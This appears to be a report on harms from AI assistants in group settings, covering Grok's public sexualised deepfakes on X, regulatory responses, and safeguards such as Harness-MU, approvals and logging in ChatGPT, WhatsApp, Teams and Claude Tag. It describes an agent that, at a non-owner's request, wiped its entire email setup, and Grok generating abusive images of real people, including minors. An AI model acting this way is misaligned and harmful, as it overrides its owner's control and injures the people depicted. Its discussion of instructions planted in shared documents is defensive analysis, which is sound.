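In the best-known case of misuse in a public conversation, users of X asked Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress people in photographs, and the resulting images spread on the platform. Users could make the request in a public reply to the person's own post. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the photographs as ordinary ones that people had posted online. The targets included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

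Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Some of the images showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

Someone who makes such an image with a private app still has to distribute it. When Grok answered in a thread, it posted the image under the target's own post, where the target's followers, friends and perhaps colleagues could see it. The target might learn of it only after others had seen it.

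#### What X changed

At the start of January 2026, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The warning put the responsibility on the people who asked for the content, but on 7 January Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualized deepfakes.

Later that month, X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and argued that this would make it easier to hold abusers accountable. It also announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block addresses the harm much more directly. A subscription makes users easier to trace, but many had already made their requests in public, under their account names, without being deterred.

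#### What regulators have done

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January over Grok's sexual deepfakes. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

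The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban makes the prohibition clearer, since a regulator no longer has to argue that undressing people is one of a platform's systemic risks. But almost a year after the images appeared, enforcement looks weaker than the rules.

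#### Why access rules would not have helped

Everyone in the thread could already see the original photograph, so no access rule forbade Grok from using it. The people who asked didn't need to impersonate anyone. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, Grok served the requester, and the sum had no term for the person in the photograph. An assistant that handles pictures of people therefore needs rules about what it may do to someone, as well as about who may see what.

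### Safeguards and their costs

#### Checking who is asking

An assistant should take a person's identity from their login, not from what they write. This works well in a chat channel but not on a phone call or a shared speaker. There, the assistant should send sensitive answers, such as those about leave records, to the person's own account.

Telling a model who everyone is doesn't guarantee that it will use the information. Yang and colleagues added a list of verified identities and a procedure for resolving conflicts to the prompts of four models. Accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3 30B, fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not clearly change for the other two. The researchers also gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 7 points, which suggests that it still deferred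 somewhat to senior titles.

Identity checks can delay or exclude honest people, such as a manager who needs to approve an urgent payment but has lost their phone. The checks also don't stop instructions planted in a document that a trusted colleague shared in good faith. To guard against those, the assistant should treat text in documents as information and take orders only from the people in the conversation.

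#### Giving the assistant less access

Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant has only the access it needs for the task. Like the participant-aware access rule described earlier, this limit protects secrets even from a skilled attacker, but the manager must take legitimate questions about leave elsewhere.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces permissions with software outside the model. Before the model runs, the software works out what each person may see. It then writes to each person through a separate copy of the model that has no access to the others' conversations. Finally, it scans each reply and substitutes a refusal if the reply contains protected words that the recipient may not see.

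On the access-control task from Muses-Bench, all four models tested reached a perfect privacy score. Utility rose from 60–72% to 99% on three of them, and from 26% to 59% on GPT-4.1 nano.

The perfect privacy score is weak evidence of good privacy, because the final scan blocks exactly the replies that the test counts as leaks. These are replies to an unauthorised person that contain one of the protected words. A reply that gave a salary as "a little over ninety thousand" could pass both the scan and the test. Before the scan, DeepSeek V4 Pro's privacy score was 93.2%, compared with 92.6% without Harness-MU, so separating the conversations had hardly reduced its leaks. The improvement in utility is more meaningful, because the scan can't explain it. Models seem to help authorised people more readily when an attacker isn't part of the same conversation.

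The separate copies use more computing, but they run in parallel, and in one test the system finished 11% sooner than the ordinary assistant. Fan and colleagues also assume that each person's identity and permissions are correct, so an impersonator with a stolen password would receive everything the real person is allowed to see.

A simpler safeguard is to add a warning to the model's instructions, but its effect is hard to predict. In CoSec, the same warning cut DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's disclosure rate from 83% to 59% in OpenClaw but left it at 96% in Hermes.

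#### Asking the person affected

Before the assistant deletes a file or shares something written in confidence, it can ask for permission, but it has to ask the colleague who owns the file or wrote the text. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, someone who didn't own an agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed wiping its whole email setup, asked the requester twice for confirmation and went ahead. The owner had no say and lost the use of the email setup, and the email was still on the provider's server.

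Waiting for a colleague's approval takes time, so the team should require it only for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose people make 200 requests a week that affect a colleague, and two of them are malicious. Requiring approval for every request delays 198 honest ones. If only 20 of the requests would be hard to undo, and both malicious ones are among them, the team can stop the same two while delaying only 18 honest ones. If the colleague doesn't answer, the assistant should normally leave things as they are, though a company may want someone else to decide in an emergency.

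Asking the people depicted for permission would not work for images like those on X. A person with a large following might get hundreds of requests to approve pictures of themselves undressed, and the requests would themselves be harassment. The assistant should refuse to make such images rather than ask for approval.

#### Keeping a record of who asked

A log that links each action to the person who requested it lets a victim find out what happened, and protects anyone an impersonator has tried to blame. The log should also record which document or memory the assistant relied on, because otherwise a planted instruction will look like a request from whoever was using the assistant at the time.

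Logs cause almost no delay and no wrongful refusals, but they help only after the harm is done. Logging also means keeping more information about people, including everyone who asked an awkward but legitimate question. An employee who wants to know how to report harassment may not ask if the manager can read the log. The company could let people see requests that concern them, and give full access only to someone outside the team.

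#### Refusing to protect somebody else

Some requests are wrong whoever makes them, the clearest example being a request for a sexualised picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Suppose users ask an assistant for 1,000 edits to photographs of people, and 40 of the requests are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 38 abusive images and refuse about 19 harmless requests, perhaps including some from people editing their own beach photographs. Annoying 19 users seems acceptable if it protects 38 people from serious harm.

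An assistant should help people describe what somebody did, but refuse to write insults about that person or invent accusations. If it refused every request to criticise a colleague, nobody could use it to report bullying or write an honest appraisal. When it refuses in a group, it should be brief and not repeat the request, because a long public explanation would draw attention to the person it is trying to protect.

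### A request from the real manager

Suppose the manager, using their own account, asks the assistant to list every mistake that the colleague in treatment has made this year. The manager is allowed to read all the messages involved, and every item on the list would be true.

The assistant can't tell whether the manager is preparing a routine appraisal or wants to dismiss the colleague for being ill and needs a pretext. Refusing would obstruct an ordinary part of a manager's job, but a list made up only of mistakes would make almost anyone look incompetent.

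The assistant could instead offer a summary of the colleague's work over the year, with both successes and mistakes and a link to the original message for each. It should leave out anything about health and use the same format for everyone on the team. If the manager insists on seeing only the mistakes, the assistant could refer the request to human resources, which would delay an honest appraisal by a day or two.

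The colleague should also be able to see the summary and correct it before anyone relies on it. An assistant can search a year of messages for one person's errors in a minute. Without one, the search would take a manager days, and few would bother. The company should therefore decide who may ask for such a search, and tell its employees, before it lets the assistant read the channel.

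## What developers report doing and how much of it has been tested

Many of the safeguards against these risks are only research proposals, and companies advertise others without publishing any test of them. A company may announce a safeguard without having built it well or knowing whether it works. A real test measures whether the safeguard reduces the harm.

### Counting risks and responses

Chen and colleagues give the broadest count in a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without estimating the size of any effect. They searched five research databases for papers from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. Removing duplicates left 3,470, of which they read 237 in full and accepted 48. They found ten more papers through Google Scholar and citations, for a total of 58.

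To qualify, a paper had to involve an assistant organised around one user, show that another person became involved, and trace a risk to that involvement. Chen and colleagues then divided the papers into risk instances, each the smallest case that links another person's involvement to an identifiable risk. A paper on shared accounts might contribute one instance for exposed chats and another for people censoring themselves. The researchers found 118 instances and recorded what each paper did about them:

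| Response | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented or tested | 32 | 27% |
| Proposed only | 70 | 59% |
| None | 16 | 14% |

Not all of the 32 responses necessarily worked, because a safeguard counts as implemented once researchers have built it.

The count probably understates the work on safeguards in other ways. Chen and colleagues excluded papers that introduced a safeguard without tracing a complete risk. They also recorded responses separately for each instance of a risk, so a risk that one team demonstrated can be listed as having only a proposed response even if another team has reduced it. Their description of implemented privacy measures leaves out the two defences tested in MuPPET.

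Planning for a group is one of the areas where developers report doing the least. The only implemented approach lets one person's assistant detect that it lacks information and request it from another person's assistant. Chen and colleagues found no method that reliably turns several people's wishes into a plan that is both feasible and fair.

Research on consent is also limited. Researchers have built tools that crop a headset's camera images or filter out nearby voices, but the review lists bystander opt-outs and visible signs of recording only as proposals. The review records no response to some risks in speech, such as a reply that harms someone else within earshot.

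#### Why the counts don't measure danger

Chen and colleagues also counted the instances by type of risk:

| Type of risk | Instances | Supported by the paper's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Information crossing from one person to another | 52 | 36 |
| Confused authority or control of resources | 21 | 18 |
| Confused speakers and badly timed turns | 20 | 17 |
| Poor coordination of a group's work | 17 | 15 |
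| Social disruption | 8 | 8 |

Privacy has more than six times as many instances as social disruption, but these counts don't measure how common the failures are. Researchers can test thousands of synthetic chats for leaks in a few days, but they need interviews or months of observation to find out whether an assistant has damaged a friendship. One paper can also contribute several instances. *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study of personal agents, contributed eight, as many as the whole social disruption category.

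The counts don't measure severity either. An assistant that sets the heating for the wrong person and one that reveals a bank account could each count as one instance. Even "supported by the paper's own data" covers anything from a few interviews to a large experiment.

The review also did not systematically cover industry reports, policy guidance or legal cases, so it omits much of the evidence about Grok's sexualised images and about recording without consent, including the lawsuits against note-taking companies. If a company tested a safeguard internally and described it only in a product document, the search would probably have missed it.

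### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI announced several safeguards for its group chats. It left personal memory out of them and required people to accept an invitation before joining. Everyone could see who was in the chat and leave at any time. If someone under 18 took part, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for the whole group. Parents could also turn group chats off for their children.

These choices were sensible but left gaps. Anyone in a group could pass on the link, so the invitation protected the person joining better than the people already there. When a user added a friend to an existing private chat, ChatGPT made a copy for the group. The original stayed separate, but the copy presumably included whatever that user had already written, and a rule about memory wouldn't prevent that disclosure.

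The setting for minors worked only if OpenAI knew who was under 18. It might also have revealed a minor's presence if the adults noticed ChatGPT becoming more cautious. OpenAI reported positive early feedback within a week of launching the pilot, but its announcement includes no figures on leaks, badly timed replies or how well the setting for minors worked.

Since July 9, 2026, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, but people elsewhere can keep writing in them as long as messaging remains enabled. Members can still read the old messages, files and images, so the closure doesn't remove anything private that somebody shared.

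OpenAI says the closure was meant to simplify the product, so it is not evidence that the safeguards failed. The company plans to apply what it learned to later products. Other developers would benefit if it also published how often ChatGPT spoke at the wrong time or how often people removed someone from a group.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp groups

WhatsApp promises that only a participant can start an exchange with Meta AI in a group chat. Under the original rule in Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), the assistant read only messages that mentioned "@Meta AI" and messages that someone replied to with that tag. According to WhatsApp's Help Center, as reported by the fact-checking site Factly, Meta receives only messages that mention the assistant or that someone intentionally shares with it.

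This rule keeps Meta AI from reading the whole conversation, but it lets one member share another member's words. Suppose the colleague in treatment describes a side effect in a WhatsApp group, and a friend replies, "@Meta AI, is this serious?" Under the 2023 rule, the assistant would read the colleague's message as well as the friend's question. According to the digital rights group EFF, exchanges with Meta AI are not end-to-end encrypted, and Meta can use them for training. The colleague has not agreed to give up that encryption or to let Meta train on the message.

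A group can prevent this with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops members from using the group's messages for AI features. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) recommends it for sensitive conversations, such as those in a health support group. But the setting is off by default, and any member can switch it on or off unless an administrator locks it. Asking whoever creates a group to choose a setting at the start would make more sense.

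#### Private questions about a group's messages

In May 2026, Meta (2026) announced Side Chat, which lets one person ask Meta AI about a conversation in a separate panel that nobody else can see. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reports that very few users had access at first. Side Chat uses Private Processing, a system that handles messages in isolated hardware, where Meta says it can't read them.

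Private Processing is unusual among these products' safeguards because outside experts have examined it. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it audited the system before WhatsApp launched AI message summaries and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity.

One of the serious flaws involved a check in which the phone, before sending any messages, compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's software with the one it expects. The auditors found that the server loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to run code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. Meta now restricts what the files can contain. Before the launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially,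 and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

This audit and a second by another security company, NCC Group, found serious flaws, which Meta repaired. WABetaInfo describes the results less accurately when it writes that the audits confirmed that the system "meets strong privacy and security standards". NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that the second audit also covered message summaries. Both audits came before Side Chat, so they don't show whether Meta introduced new flaws when it added that feature.

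The audits also tested only whether Meta or an attacker could read the messages, not whether a summary misrepresents a member or whether Side Chat helps one member work out another's secret. Even with perfect protection from Meta, a group could still suffer most of the harms that its members can do to one another.

Product documents can also be out of date. In September 2026, some users reported that they could no longer tag Meta AI in groups, although WhatsApp's Help Center still listed the feature. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) found no confirmation of a change and noted that Advanced Chat Privacy or an old version of the app could also disable tagging.

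### Microsoft's meeting assistants

Microsoft offers two kinds of assistant in Teams. Copilot answers one person privately, while Facilitator answers in the meeting chat, where everyone can see the question and the reply. Facilitator also writes shared notes. Microsoft allows Facilitator by default, but an organisation's administrators can block it for everyone or for particular groups. They can also turn off just the notes, but only for the whole organisation.

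If an organiser labels a meeting highly confidential, the notes don't automatically get the same label. Microsoft (2025) suggested not using Facilitator in meetings where people will discuss sensitive information, but this requires the host to predict when they will. On the team's call, nobody could have known beforehand that the guest would mention their company's money troubles.

The notes also cover only one language per meeting. If the colleague with the accent explains a problem in another language to a teammate who also speaks it, the notes leave that part out. Microsoft's documentation is useful to buyers because it discloses this limitation, but it does not report how accurate the notes are for people with different accents, which the team would also need to know.

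Guests have the least control. In July, Windows Latest (2026) described a switch that would let organisers and participants, but not guests, turn off a meeting's AI features. Microsoft says that people from outside the organisation can't open Facilitator's notes. A guest could therefore appear in notes that they can't prevent or check.

Facilitator also used to work in group chats, where Microsoft let only users with the full chat history call on it. This restriction would stop someone who joined late from using the assistant to find out what others had written earlier. It is a simple version of the rule that an assistant should use only what every recipient may see. Microsoft now lists group chats as unsupported, so the restriction currently offers no protection there.

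### What four companies leave to other people

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, more closely resembles the team's text channel, so the table lists it with the other three products.

| Product | Main safeguard | What the company leaves to others | What its documents don't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chats | No personal memory in the group | Members decide who receives the link | Leaks and badly timed replies |
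| Meta AI in WhatsApp | It reads only what members send it | Members decide whether to share one another's words | How often members share without permission |
| Microsoft Facilitator | Administrators can block it | Hosts decide which meetings are too sensitive | Accuracy for different speakers |
| Claude Tag | Separate memory for each private channel | Administrators set the access for each channel | How often a member learns something they shouldn't |

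Leaving decisions to people who know the group is often reasonable, since Anthropic can't know which files a team's guest should see. But a company could measure how often administrators choose settings that expose too much, and change the defaults if many do.

### Warnings and tests in research papers

Researchers often use an ethics statement or a discussion of limitations to describe harms their work could cause. These warnings can guide later studies, but they don't show that anyone has prevented those harms.

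In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework to help researchers decide whether to release a chatbot, along with automated checks modelled on the small tests that programmers run on software. They focused on chatbots that produce offensive content, respond badly to a user's offensive content, or give dangerous advice in an emergency. They discussed leaks of personal information and worse performance for some demographic groups only briefly, as outside their scope. Both problems are central to conversations among several people, so a developer who relied on this framework alone would miss much of what can go wrong in a group.

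Dinan and colleagues also cautioned that their tests can reveal errors but can't prove there are none. Suppose a company gives an assistant an invented secret from one member's private chat, asks it 300 questions in a group, and sees no leak. A system that leaked in 1% of such replies would pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The company could be fairly confident the rate is below 1%, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 leaks in a million similar replies.

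More recent researchers have tested some of the concerns they raise. For example, Ambilduke and colleagues tested for stereotypes about age. Bhatt and colleagues left their concern about incorrect access lists to future work, as Huang and colleagues did with the memory filter they suggested. A buyer should treat untested recommendations as promising ideas until someone tries them.

### Safeguards that conflict

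Some safeguards reduce one problem but make another worse. Keeping a record of who said what reduces confusion between speakers, but it stores more data about each of them. An assistant that says less leaks less private information but is also less helpful, as happened under the strictest privacy instructions in MuPPET.

Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants adapt to changes in their surroundings, for instance by restricting what they share when someone new arrives. To do this, a kitchen speaker would have to keep listening or watching for visitors, which many visitors object to. It could also mistake a visitor for a family member and relax its restrictions. A button marked "guests are here" would need no extra sensing, though the family would have to remember to press it.

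Windows Latest reports that Microsoft is testing a version of Facilitator that listens for participants who seem confused and posts an explanation in the chat. This could help someone who is too shy to ask, but the software has to judge people's understanding from how they speak. If it mistakes an accent or a pause for confusion, it may embarrass someone who understood.

Requiring approval protects people from actions they didn't want, but each request interrupts somebody. If requests come too often, people may start approving them without reading, which still delays the team but gives it little protection. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how often an assistant asks for approval, how much delay and effort this causes, and how many mistakes it prevents.

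WhatsApp's two ways of using Meta AI force a choice between privacy from Meta and openness within the group. When a member tags Meta AI in a group chat, both the group and Meta can see the question. Side Chat hides the question from both, so one member could ask it to analyse everything a friend has written without the friend ever knowing. Advanced Chat Privacy resolves this by blocking both uses, but it also removes summaries that some members may want. A better setting might allow private summaries only if the whole group had agreed to them.

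### Two people sharing a microphone

Suppose four of the six colleagues join the weekly call from their own computers, while the manager and the colleague with the accent share one microphone in a meeting room. The assistant can identify the four by their connections, without analysing their voices. It receives a single stream of sound from the room, so it might record the colleague's promise as the manager's, or the reverse.

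Stored voiceprints would help the assistant tell the two speakers apart every week, but could also let it recognise them in other meetings. A camera could show who was speaking, but would also film anyone else who came in. The assistant could leave out every task whose owner was uncertain, but the team might then forget them.

The team could instead check the list. Suppose the call produces 30 tasks, ten of them from the meeting room. Having all six people approve every task would take 180 checks a week, while having only the two people in the room check those ten would take 20. Both should see all ten, because someone who sees only the tasks under their own name can't tell if the assistant has given one of theirs to the other person.

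The two people could reasonably say their names at the start, if both agree, so that the assistant can build temporary voice profiles. The assistant would delete these after the call and mark each task from the room as unconfirmed until both people had checked it. This should prevent most mix-ups without a camera, permanent voiceprints or 160 of the checks.

The manager and the colleague may still disagree. If the manager insists that the colleague promised to finish the tests by Friday, the colleague may find it hard to object, and the transcript may name the wrong speaker. The company could keep the audio from the room for two days and let either person replay the disputed sentence. The recording would also include the guest's voice, which the microphone picks up from the loudspeaker, so the guest would need to know before the call that the company will keep the audio for two days.
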